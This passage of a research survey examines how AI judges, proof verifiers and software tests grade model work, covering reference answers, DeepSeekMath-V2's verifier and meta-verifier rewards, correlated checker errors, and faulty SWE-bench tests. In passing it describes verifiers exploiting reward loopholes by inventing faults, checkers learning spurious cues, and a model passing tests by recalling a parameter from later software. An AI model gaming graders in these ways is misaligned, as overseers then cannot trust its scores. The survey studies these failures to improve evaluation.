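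The table supports this mainly at its two ends. A reference made little difference to judging summaries or descriptions of data, though the references were more than twice as similar to the texts for descriptions of data as for summaries. The four tasks also differ in other ways, so a comparison within one task is better. Zhang and colleagues made one on MT-Bench, using GPT-4's own answers as references. When the judge had a reference, it agreed with people more often on responses that were closer to the reference, whereas its agreement hardly varied with similarity when it had none.

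References did not hurt the judging of summaries here as they did in FRANK. Shi and colleagues likewise found that references helped with summaries written to specific instructions, raising judges' accuracy in picking the better of two from 71.0% to 74.5%. The tasks may explain the difference. A judge looking for factual errors can wrongly doubt a sentence because the reference omits what it says. But a judge choosing between two summaries compares both with the same reference, so if both depart from it, the penalties partly cancel out.

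Marking guidance and sample essays can change the marks a judge gives to essays without improving the judgement. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* covers 55 exam scripts of five physics essays each. Marking guidance did not bring the AI markers' ranking of the scripts closer to the human ranking. Sample essays with known marks moved the AI markers' average close to the human average, but also made their marks span a narrower range than human markers used. The ranking still had almost no relation to the human one, so a matching average does not show that a marker can tell good essays from bad. Human essay marks are themselves unreliable, which limits what any such comparison can show.

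### Correct answers missing from the key

Even short factual questions can have more acceptable answers than the answer key lists. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* describes a question that asks where a river begins and ends, with a reference that gives only the end. Other answers failed because they used a different name or paraphrased the reference. In one sample, requiring the reference's exact wording failed 48 of 115 correct answers and passed none of the 26 wrong ones. AI judges are more flexible, but they too were more often strict than lenient in the errors mentioned earlier, with 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones.

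In another sample, annotators found 26 answers to be factually correct even though labels based on the references had marked them wrong. AI judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, while judges that received retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. The low scores are partly due to selection, since the group included only answers already marked wrong against the references, so the increase with independent facts is more informative.

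The researchers then had annotators look up the facts for 400 of 998 new answers, without seeing the references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong against the references were in fact correct, while about 4% of those marked right were wrong. A mismatch with the reference was therefore much weaker evidence of a wrong answer than a match was of a correct one.

Some gaps in an answer key show up in the results. While developing *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early literacy, the researchers noticed that many models kept giving the same "wrong" answer, a valid synonym that the key had left out.

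### Trusting a match but investigating a mismatch

One reply is to keep the reference but stop treating a mismatch as proof of error. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* proposes a grader called FactForm, which accepts an answer that matches a reference unless the answer also gets something wrong about what was asked. For other answers, it consults a short factual note. A language model writes the note from the question and Wikipedia passages alone, so the answer under review can't influence the evidence.

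On the new answers, FactForm had a balanced error (the average of its errors on right and wrong answers) of 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best judge that saw only the references. On average, FactForm took 0.082 points off correct answers, compared with 0.198 for that judge, but gave wrong answers 0.073 points instead of 0.027. It was less accurate on the answers marked right in the references, with a balanced error of 0.244 against 0.192. The extra work therefore improves accuracy where references are incomplete, but may not where they are complete. It also depends on Wikipedia covering the topic.

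### Using several reference solutions

A second reply is to collect more references. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) did this for olympiad proofs in *RefGrader*, using solutions from a maths contest forum. They argue that a grader that can solve a problem one way may still be unable to judge how close an incomplete attempt by another method was to succeeding. A grader given only one reference solution has the same problem.

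Their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, groups the solutions to a problem by similarity and uses the group closest to the proof under review as the reference. The full version also breaks the reference into main steps and divides seven points among them. The researchers tested this on 90 proofs of problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad and on a dozen models' proofs of problems from two 2025 olympiads. The table gives the average difference from human scores on a seven-point scale.

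| What the grader used | Shortlisted problems | 2025 olympiads |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Closest reference | 1.58 | 2.27 |
| Closest reference and a marking scheme built from it | 1.26 | 1.49 |

The closest reference on its own reduced the error only a little. It improved the ordering of the proofs more, raising the correlation with human scores from 0.60 to 0.70 on the shortlisted problems and from 0.66 to 0.71 on the others. Most of the reduction in error came with the marking scheme, as it did for Ma and colleagues.

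These results do not show how much the grader gained from having several solutions to choose from, because the main experiments did not test a grader given a single, unmatched solution. The method also keeps some of the narrowness it is meant to remove. Mahdavi and colleagues tell the grader that a contradiction with the reference means the proof is wrong at that step. That rule is sound if the proof and the reference make claims about the same thing. But two correct proofs can choose different values for the same symbol, as in the earlier problem about a threshold N, and a careless grader could mistake the difference for a contradiction. The grader also has no close match for a proof that uses a method nobody has posted.

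### Adapting the reference to the answer

*RevisEval* takes the idea further by giving each answer its own adapted reference. A language model first improves the answer, and the judge then compares the original with the revision. For example, the reference for an ending about dropped apples is a better-written ending about dropped apples. When the judge chooses between two answers, the model revises one of them, picked at random, and uses the other for guidance.

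Averaged over the four writing tasks, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.321 without a reference, 0.322 with the human reference and 0.343 with the adapted one. The human references made almost no difference overall because they helped on some tasks and hurt on others. For stories, agreement was only slightly higher with the adapted reference (0.251) than with none (0.238), so the main benefit of adapting the reference there was avoiding the harm caused by the human one.

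The exceptions fit the distinction between tasks with one acceptable answer and tasks with many. Adapted references did no better than human ones on translation. They did slightly worse than GPT-4's ordinary answers on LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice when a response doesn't follow its instructions exactly. Accuracy was 72.6% without a reference, 79.9% with an ordinary answer and 79.0% with an adapted one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these tasks usually have a single right response, which leaves little to adapt.

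GPT-4 was 1 to 4 points more accurate on the three chatbot tests with an adapted reference than when it voted three times without a reference. Calling a model twice may therefore explain part of any gain, but probably not all of it.

The method has a drawback that these averages do not show. A human-written reference adds outside knowledge, while an adapted one contains only what the reviser knows. If the reviser overlooks a mistake, it stays in the reference, and the wrong answer then matches it. Krumdick and colleagues found a similar problem when judges used their own answers as references. The reviser's ability matters. A small Llama judge was right 59.9% of the time with no reference, 65.9% with references revised by a Llama model and 70.4% with references revised by GPT-4.

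### Telling the judge to credit other methods

The easiest response to this concern is to tell the overseer that the reference is not the only acceptable answer. A proof-grading prompt printed in *QED-Nano* (2026) describes the reference solution as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", so a proof that matches it should get credit, but one that doesn't match can also be right. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* used an AI judge to compare two graders' feedback, with a prompt that told the judge to solve the problem independently and that the student's solution need not match the reference.

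It is less clear how well such instructions work. In the proof-grading study by Ma and colleagues, providing the solution and marking scheme raised o3's scores for strong proofs, so reference material does not necessarily cause false rejections. But flexible instructions helped only one of the three judges. A direct test would measure how many valid alternatives, identified by experts in advance, the judge rejected with and without the instruction.

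Shi and colleagues offer indirect evidence that a reference answer narrows judgement. Their judges were 77.7% accurate when told simply to pick the response more like the reference, so matching alone produced most of the gain reported earlier, from 73.7% to 79.1%. Even the prompt that produced the 79.1% accuracy told judges to discourage content that went beyond the reference, which is nearly the opposite of giving credit for alternative answers.

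That is a problem for the claim that references narrow judgement on open-ended tasks. One possible reply is that people who compare chatbot responses mostly reward accuracy and following instructions, and good responses resemble each other in both respects. Good creative responses should vary more, but the evidence on creative tasks is mixed. When Shi and colleagues trained two models using reference-based verdicts, one improved considerably on creative tasks and the other improved less.

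### When a reference helps

These results fit a simple condition. Suppose that, without a reference, an overseer accepts a share *a* of right work and rejects a share *r* of wrong work. With a reference, it rejects a share *s* of wrong work. Let *c* be the reference's coverage, which is the share of right work that the overseer can recognise as matching it, and suppose that the overseer accepts all of this. Of the right work that does not match, it accepts a share *u* anyway. The overseer then accepts c + (1 − c)u of all right work, and the reference raises balanced accuracy when

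c + (1 − c)u + s > a + r

For an overseer who only compares, *u* is zero and the condition becomes

c > a − (s − r)

Coverage can therefore be lower than the overseer's unaided acceptance rate by at most the amount that the reference improves the rejection of wrong work. In the invented example at the start, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, or 36 of 60 right answers, where the comparer and the checker tied.

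Coverage depends on which correct answers people or models actually submit. A question with a hundred correct answers can still have coverage near 1 if almost everyone gives the one in the key. Leaving one synonym out of the key can lower coverage a lot if most models use it. Software tests that reject correct fixes also have incomplete coverage.

On FRANK, giving the judge a reference along with the article raised the share of wrong sentences it flagged from 84.4% to 93.1%, a gain of 8.7 points. But the share of correct sentences it accepted fell from 69.5% to 30.5%, when a fall to 60.8% would already have cancelled that gain. On the single-answer questions, the reference improved both shares.

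The replies affect different parts of the condition. Extra references and adapted references raise *c*, while instructions and independent facts raise *u*. Changes that raise *u* can also make the overseer more likely to accept wrong work, which lowers *s*. FactForm lowered *s* somewhat, but it gained more on right answers than it lost on wrong ones.

The condition also explains why the same reference can help one overseer and hinder another. An overseer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a low *a* + *r*, so even a reference with modest coverage helps. One who judges nearly everything correctly has an *a* + *r* close to 2 and benefits only if coverage is almost complete.

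Whether a reference increases the number of correct verdicts also depends on how much of the work is right. If a share *p* of the work is right, the reference helps only when the drop in the false-accept rate, multiplied by 1 − *p*, exceeds the rise in the false-reject rate, multiplied by *p*. When 90% of the work is right, the false-accept rate must fall by more than nine percentage points for each point the false-reject rate rises. A reference that helps with a weak model's answers could therefore do more harm than good with a strong model's, unless the strong model's mistakes are so much harder to spot unaided that the reference improves detection by much more.

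A developer can estimate how well a reference covers the valid answers by having people check a sample of rejected work without seeing the reference, as the annotators of the 400 factual answers did. Checking only the accepted work would miss valid alternatives that the reference does not cover, because those end up among the rejects.

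## The case for checking work without a reference answer

An overseer who checks work on its merits should have no special trouble with valid alternative solutions. *DeepSeekMath-V2* observes that people can find faults in a proof without a reference solution, as they must when a problem is still open, and argues that language models can learn to do the same. Proofs suit this argument well because a proof should contain nearly everything a reader needs to check it.

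### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to find faults

The model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The researchers began with 17,503 contest problems that require a proof and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

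With these scores, the researchers trained a verifier by reinforcement learning. The verifier read a problem and a proof, listed any faults and gave a score. If the experts' score was *s* and the verifier's was *s′*, it earned

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward has a loophole, because a verifier can give a flawed proof the right score and invent the fault. So the experts also rated some of the verifier's reports, considering whether the faults existed and justified the score. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to make the same judgement, and its rating became part of the reward:

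R_verifier = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. A report could now earn nothing if it gave the correct score but cited a fault that didn't exist. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, so some of the rise may only reflect the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly.

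The verifier then served as the grader for training a proof writer, which had to assess its own proof as well:

R_writer = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self)

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_self is high when the writer's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the writer describes the flaws accurately. A writer whose proof deserves 0 can still earn 0.24 by describing the flaw correctly, but earns nothing by claiming that the proof is right. Without this training, the writer tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

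As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to label them. The researchers therefore automated the labelling:

1. The verifier checks each proof *n* times, independently.
2. The meta-verifier examines each report of a fault *m* times, and the report counts only if a majority of these reviews confirm it.
3. If at least *k* of the reports with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, it gets 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the data.

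In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The researchers describe the people who gave the final marks only as "mathematical experts" and call the graders of another test "our experts", so the marking may not have been independent of DeepSeek. The model's proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

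Checking work without a reference answer may not require special training. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used only prompts. A model wrote a solution, looked for faults, could strike out its own mistaken complaints, and revised. The pipeline accepted a solution only if it passed all five checks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, it solved five of the six IMO problems. When the same models picked the best of 32 attempts instead, they earned between 21% and 38% of the marks. MathArena, a separate project that tests models on new competitions, ran the Gemini version on a university contest, where it scored 94.5% against 57.7% for Gemini alone. These gains came from revision as well as checking. Huang and Yang say that the checker seldom misses critical errors and that running it again usually catches the ones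 it missed, but they did not measure either rate.

### Confirming a fault and finding one

A checker looking for faults has to examine every step and work out what could go wrong there, while a checker confirming a fault starts with a place and a specific complaint. Suppose step 23 of a 40-step proof divides by *x* − *y*, and nothing rules out *x* = *y*. A checker reading from the top may pass over the division as routine. A checker told that step 23 may divide by zero only has to look for an earlier line showing that *x* and *y* differ. The complaint turns an open search into a yes-or-no question about one step, roughly as a reference answer does for a whole task.

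The DeepSeek researchers report that reviewing complaints is easier than finding faults and that models learn it from fewer examples, though they give no figures for the comparison. Ospanov and colleagues apply a similar idea to grading by having a model argue for each mark from 0 to 7, then judge how fair each mark is. Their method reduced grading error by 14% compared with an earlier grader, although some of the reduction may come from sampling the model many times.

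Confirmation removes false alarms, and so prevents false rejects, but the meta-verifier only receives faults that a checker has already reported. To reduce false accepts, the overseer has to search again for faults the checkers missed.

### When searching again helps

Suppose 100 proofs are flawed and a single check misses 40 of them on average. The overseer passes a proof only if every check passes it. The number of flawed proofs that get through depends on whether the checks miss the same ones.

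| How the misses fall | Pass 1 check | Pass 5 checks | Pass 64 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: each check has a 40% chance of missing each flaw | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly shared: every check misses the same 10, and has a one-in-three chance of missing each of the others | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Fully shared: every check misses the same 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Suppose a batch has 100 flawed proofs and 25 correct ones, and each check passes 40% of the flawed proofs and all of the correct ones. If the checks miss flaws independently, a flawed proof's chance of passing five checks is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If their misses are fully shared, the chance stays at 40% however many checks are run. An accepted proof has five clean checks in either case, but about 25 of the 26 accepted proofs are correct if misses are independent, and only 25 of 65 if they are fully shared.

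False alarms also accumulate. If each check independently rejects 5% of correct proofs, requiring a proof to pass five checks rejects 23% of them, and requiring it to pass 64 rejects 96%. An automatic labeller that repeats its checks many times therefore needs a way to confirm a reported error before counting it against the proof.

Different AI judges share many of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. This matches the usual formula, in which *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Among the most accurate judges, the correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even when different companies had built them. By the formula, any number of judges with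 that correlation is worth at most 1/0.56, or about 1.8, independent ones. Of the combinations tested, mixing frontier models with openly available ones gave the most accurate majority verdicts.

Such mistakes can be hard to eliminate. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two hard problems from the US national olympiad. A weaker model had written the proofs, and all contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor giving GPT-5 a correct solution fixed this. A majority vote can pass a flawed proof even if two of the five checks catch the flaw, so its failure doesn't show that all five missed it.

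### How well checkers find natural errors

Some researchers test checkers on errors they planted themselves. Ospanov and colleagues wrote 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions to olympiad problems, and none of the 20 models they tested agreed with the two experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Planted errors make it clear what a checker should find, but they may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

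*Hard2Verify*, released in October 2025, uses natural errors made by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in answering 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. Annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and marked 780 steps wrong. A step counted as wrong if it lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

The best of the 29 checkers, GPT-5, had a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on single steps and 0.90 on whole solutions. Weaker checkers mostly failed by passing nearly everything. Judging by its scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only about 14% of wrong ones. One openly available checker passed a step that claimed an identity for a whole polynomial after showing it held at a single point, and also passed a proof by cases that left out a case.

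How easily checkers caught errors also depended on which model wrote the solution. When the three writer models were used as checkers, all of them caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than those of the two stronger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, which suggests that checkers from different companies can have trouble with the same kinds of errors.

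More computation helped when it was used for one long check. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its balanced F1 from 61 to 75. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct work accepted and the share of wrong work caught, so a checker must do both well to score high. But taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by a smaller model made almost no difference.

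Newer models still have trouble with harder mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 888 model-written proofs for problems from university courses, doctoral exams and other advanced sources. Checkers saw only the problem and the proof, and had to give a verdict and explain it. Another model then compared each explanation with the experts' analysis.

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
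|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections lacked a sound explanation. That share may be a little high, since a checker could lose credit for finding a real fault that the experts had described differently or had not listed. GPT-5.5 also rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always by treating a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a choice of notation as a serious error.

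These figures probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a smaller checker gave inconsistent verdicts. The companies have also released stronger models since the tests in July 2026.

On 31 doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs were usually better at rejecting flawed ones (a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models), which fits the view that an overseer who can't solve a problem will miss errors in it. But in the same study, a 35-billion-parameter model that was among the worst at writing proofs became a competitive checker after training on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 flawed proofs that models had repaired. On 94 held-out proofs, it accepted 81% of valid proofs and rejected 77% of flawed ones, compared with 63% and 80% for GPT-5.5. The checker may have seen the problems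 during training, though not these proofs.

### Rejecting a proof if any check finds a fault

Majority voting discards a fault that only one check in five finds. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, instead reject a proof as soon as any check finds a critical error. Their most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for at most seven checks.

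In a test with GPT-5-mini on 1,000 human-graded olympiad-level solutions, a single check accepted 92% of the correct solutions and caught about 66% of the flawed ones. The stricter procedure caught 82% of the flawed solutions but accepted only 85% of the correct ones. At these rates, it gives more correct verdicts than a single check when fewer than about 70% of the solutions are correct. It used about 2.4 times as much computation as a single check. Checking the whole proof 12 times used 12 times as much, for a slightly better result.

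Some of those apparent false rejects were probably justified. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 solutions that the original graders had marked correct but GPT-5 had rejected under the strict rule. They judged that nine contained critical errors, nine contained minor slips, and two had been rejected for nonsensical reasons. For a much smaller Qwen model, 18 of 20 complaints were nonsense. The reviewers had designed the method and were responding to specific complaints, which may have made them more ready to agree. Even so, a strict rule clearly leads to fewer rejections of correct solutions when the checker seldom invents faults.

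Kong and colleagues ran the 35-billion-parameter checker eight times on each proof and required all eight checks to pass. This gives a rare chance to see to what extent one model's repeated checks make the same mistakes.

| | Single check | Eight checks, all must pass | Eight checks if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs accepted | 23% | 15% | Less than 0.001% |
| Valid proofs rejected | 19% | 21% | 81% |

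The last column is calculated from the single-check rates. The actual results are far from those values in both rows, so most of the checker's mistakes recurred from one run to the next. Because the checker repeated its false alarms and misses, the strict rule added few false alarms but also caught few additional flaws. Running the checker another 50 times would probably catch few of the remaining flaws.

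Changing how the checker reads a proof may help more than repeating the same reading. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as short blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, an idea borrowed from formal proofs. The model then checks each block separately. With GPT-5.4 mini and the strict rule over repeated runs, this method and ordinary checking each found about 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*. The block method did significantly better on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged, and it raised fewer false alarms on both tests. Extra runs tended to find more errors but also lowered the share of complaints that were real.

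Splitting a proof can also make checking less accurate. When Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues had a model judge each step and required every step to pass, it rejected so many correct proofs that overall accuracy fell. The results may differ because their steps kept the original wording, while the blocks restate what each part assumes.

### Where the training labels came from

The main objection to this position is that checkers can work without a reference answer only because the people who trained and tested them had one, or had enough expertise not to need it. DeepSeek's experts scored the first proofs and rated the first fault reports, and the annotators for *Hard2Verify* could consult the official solutions.

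A checker trained on expert labels can also learn patterns that have nothing to do with whether a proof is correct. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues examined a large public set of labelled proofs and found that a crude rule predicted 65% of the labels. The rule called a proof incorrect if the problem mentioned a triangle, and otherwise correct only if the text contained a row of three hyphens. The rule worked because models often failed at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, tended to separate sections with hyphens. GPT-4.1, which read the proofs, agreed with 61% of the labels.

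The same researchers trained a checker on labels from this set. On a different set of proofs, the share of its accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On problems with a known final answer, the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%. They suspect that the checker had mostly learned to flag missing justifications and be stricter, without getting better at the mathematics. DeepSeek's meta-verifier offers some protection when the verifier rejects a proof, because the verifier must point to a real fault. It offers less when the verifier accepts one, because there is no fault to confirm.

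DeepSeek answers the objection with automatic labelling. If the last two rounds of training needed no human labels, a checker can keep improving after the experts stop labelling. The researchers say the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but they give no rate of agreement. This at least suggests that each new round of training does not have to take more of the experts' time.

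The models that produced the automatic labels had learned from expert scores, so the labels' agreement with experts doesn't show that a checker could have started without them. It also doesn't show that automatic labels correct for the flaws a verifier tends to miss. Under the labelling rule, a proof gets full marks, a label of 1, when no reported fault is confirmed. If all the checks miss the same flaw, the flawed proof enters the training data as correct, and the verifier is rewarded for passing it. Average agreement with experts across all labels could hide this problem. A more useful measure would be the share of proofs labelled 1 in which experts, searching independently, find a serious error.

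The final exams leave a similar gap. Experts could mark the IMO and Putnam proofs, and their marks are the reason to believe that 64 checks with no errors found were evidence of a correct proof. When no available expert can judge a proof, the same result might mean that the proof is right or that the verifier missed the same error 64 times.

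## When software applies the reference answer mechanically

A program that compares work with a stored answer falsely rejects every valid alternative the reference doesn't cover, because it can't decide that a mismatch is harmless, as a grader who reads the work can. AI developers rely heavily on two such programs: software tests written for one accepted fix, and answer matchers that grade maths answers during training.

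### Tests taken from one accepted fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a widely used test of how well AI models repair software. Each task starts from an issue, a problem report filed on GitHub against one of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer later resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that contained both the fix and new tests. The model sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and writes its own patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that this patch must pass two sets of tests. Tests that failed before the developer's fix and pass after it check whether the issue is resolved, and tests that passed both before and after check that nothing else has broken.

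The developer wrote the new tests to check one particular fix, often knowing things that are not in the issue. In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The developers decided to retire the setting and agreed on the wording of a warning while discussing the fix. The test requires that exact wording, which nobody could work out from the issue.

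OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two more examples. One is an issue requesting that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, read Python's type hints. The accepted fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, though the issue never mentions it. If a correct patch uses a different function name, the test file fails to load, so the tests never check what the patch does.

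The other example comes from sympy, an algebra library. A single pull request fixed three problems with `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. The task describes only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three, so a model can do exactly what the task describes and still fail. OpenAI calls tests like those in the pyreverse example "narrow", because they require the work to be done in a particular way, and tests like sympy's "wide", because they require more work than the task mentions.

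Training tasks have the same faults. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a program whose help text omitted one option. A trial fix added the option to the help text, as requested in the issue. The fix still earned zero reward, because the test required a function to return the text and the fix left the function printing it. A model trained on this task would learn to avoid a correct fix.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

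In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to remove unfair ones. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified.

Many unfair tests remained after the screening. OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks: narrow tests in 35.5%, wide tests in 18.8% and other problems in 5.1%.

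The 59.4% applies only to a sample of failed tasks, which will contain an unusually large share of tasks with unfair tests because models tend to fail them. Even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would make up about 16% of all 500, above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated.

Unfair tests also reward models for having seen the reference. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly call for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

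Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported similar faults in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the code and past attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the true figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

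These percentages refer to the whole benchmark, but nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the total could be higher. The two reviews were also not fully independent, because both started from the same filtered list and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view.

A smaller study found far fewer unfair rejections. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, review 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one. With so few issues, the true share of such issues could be almost 20%. METR's question also differed from OpenAI's, because a task's tests could reject a good patch even if the patches that actually failed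 were bad. The maintainers' standard was also stricter, since they can turn down a patch that works.

### Tests that pass incomplete fixes

Developers' tests can also be too lenient, since they check only some of what a program should do. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early manual analysis of 251 patches, of which 12.75% were wrong but passed. Later estimates vary with the standard used to judge the patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study called PatchDiff, which ran all of the projects' available tests on 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified and found that 68 (7.8%) failed.

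*SWE-ABS* (2026) went further by writing stronger tests. Some run code related to the fix that the original tests never reached. Others were written to catch deliberately faulty patches that the original tests had let through. According to Wu and colleagues, the new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

The higher figure may not be more accurate, because the stronger tests also come from the accepted fix. The SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found new tests tied to details of that fix in 53 of them. They revised or removed those tests, but some problems remained. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined 55 patches that they had counted as wrong, nearly all because they failed a SWE-ABS test. An AI model judged whether the issue required the behaviour that the failed test checked: yes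 for 6 patches, no for 32 and unclear for 14. The other three had failed no test. No person repeated this classification, so the exact split is uncertain.

People also have trouble judging these cases. In the PatchDiff study, 260 of the 877 patches behaved differently from the accepted fix on some input. The researchers examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. For the other 51, about two thirds of the sample, they could not tell whether the difference was a mistake.

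Adding tests to an existing set can only reduce the number of patches that pass. It can therefore remove false accepts, but it can't make the set accept a valid patch that the original tests rejected, and it may cause more valid patches to be rejected.

METR compared test results with maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68%. METR divided approval rates by this figure, so a model whose patches were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below test pass rates with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

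Some of the rejected patches were false accepts by the tests because they failed to fix the issue or broke other code. Maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and the models, released in 2024 and 2025, had one attempt and no feedback. The study shows that passing the tests is a poor guide to whether a project would accept a patch, but it is weaker evidence about how often the tests pass code that does not work.

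A better way to check tests is to run them on many patches, including correct ones that differ from the reference. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this with 82,579 AI-written patches for 619 tasks. Wu and colleagues report that the best set-up produced tests that failed on the original program and passed on the accepted fix for 59% of tasks. The tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one for only 9% of tasks. However, patches were labelled as correct or incorrect using the benchmark's official tests, so any valid alternative that fails those tests is mislabelled as incorrect.

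The engineers who write new tasks can avoid that problem by supplying the alternatives themselves. Nearly half of the 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) come with alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grading program must classify correctly before the task is released. *SWE-sweep* (2026) instead screens out tasks whose tests require the exact text of an error message or the name of a helper function from the accepted fix.

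### Correct answers in the wrong form

An answer matcher for maths does a simpler job than a test suite. It extracts the final answer from a response, usually from a marked box, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the stored answer. Matching should be easier than grading open-ended work because most of these questions have one right answer, but that answer can be written in many forms, and the program recognises only the forms its rules cover.

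*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is an early study that measured how often software is wrong when it rejects an answer. A small reasoning model attempted each of more than 250,000 maths problems four times. A widely used matcher rejected about 226,000 responses that had a final answer in the required box. Two language models then compared the rejected answers with the stored ones, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and agreed with 199. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the response or the stored answer, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

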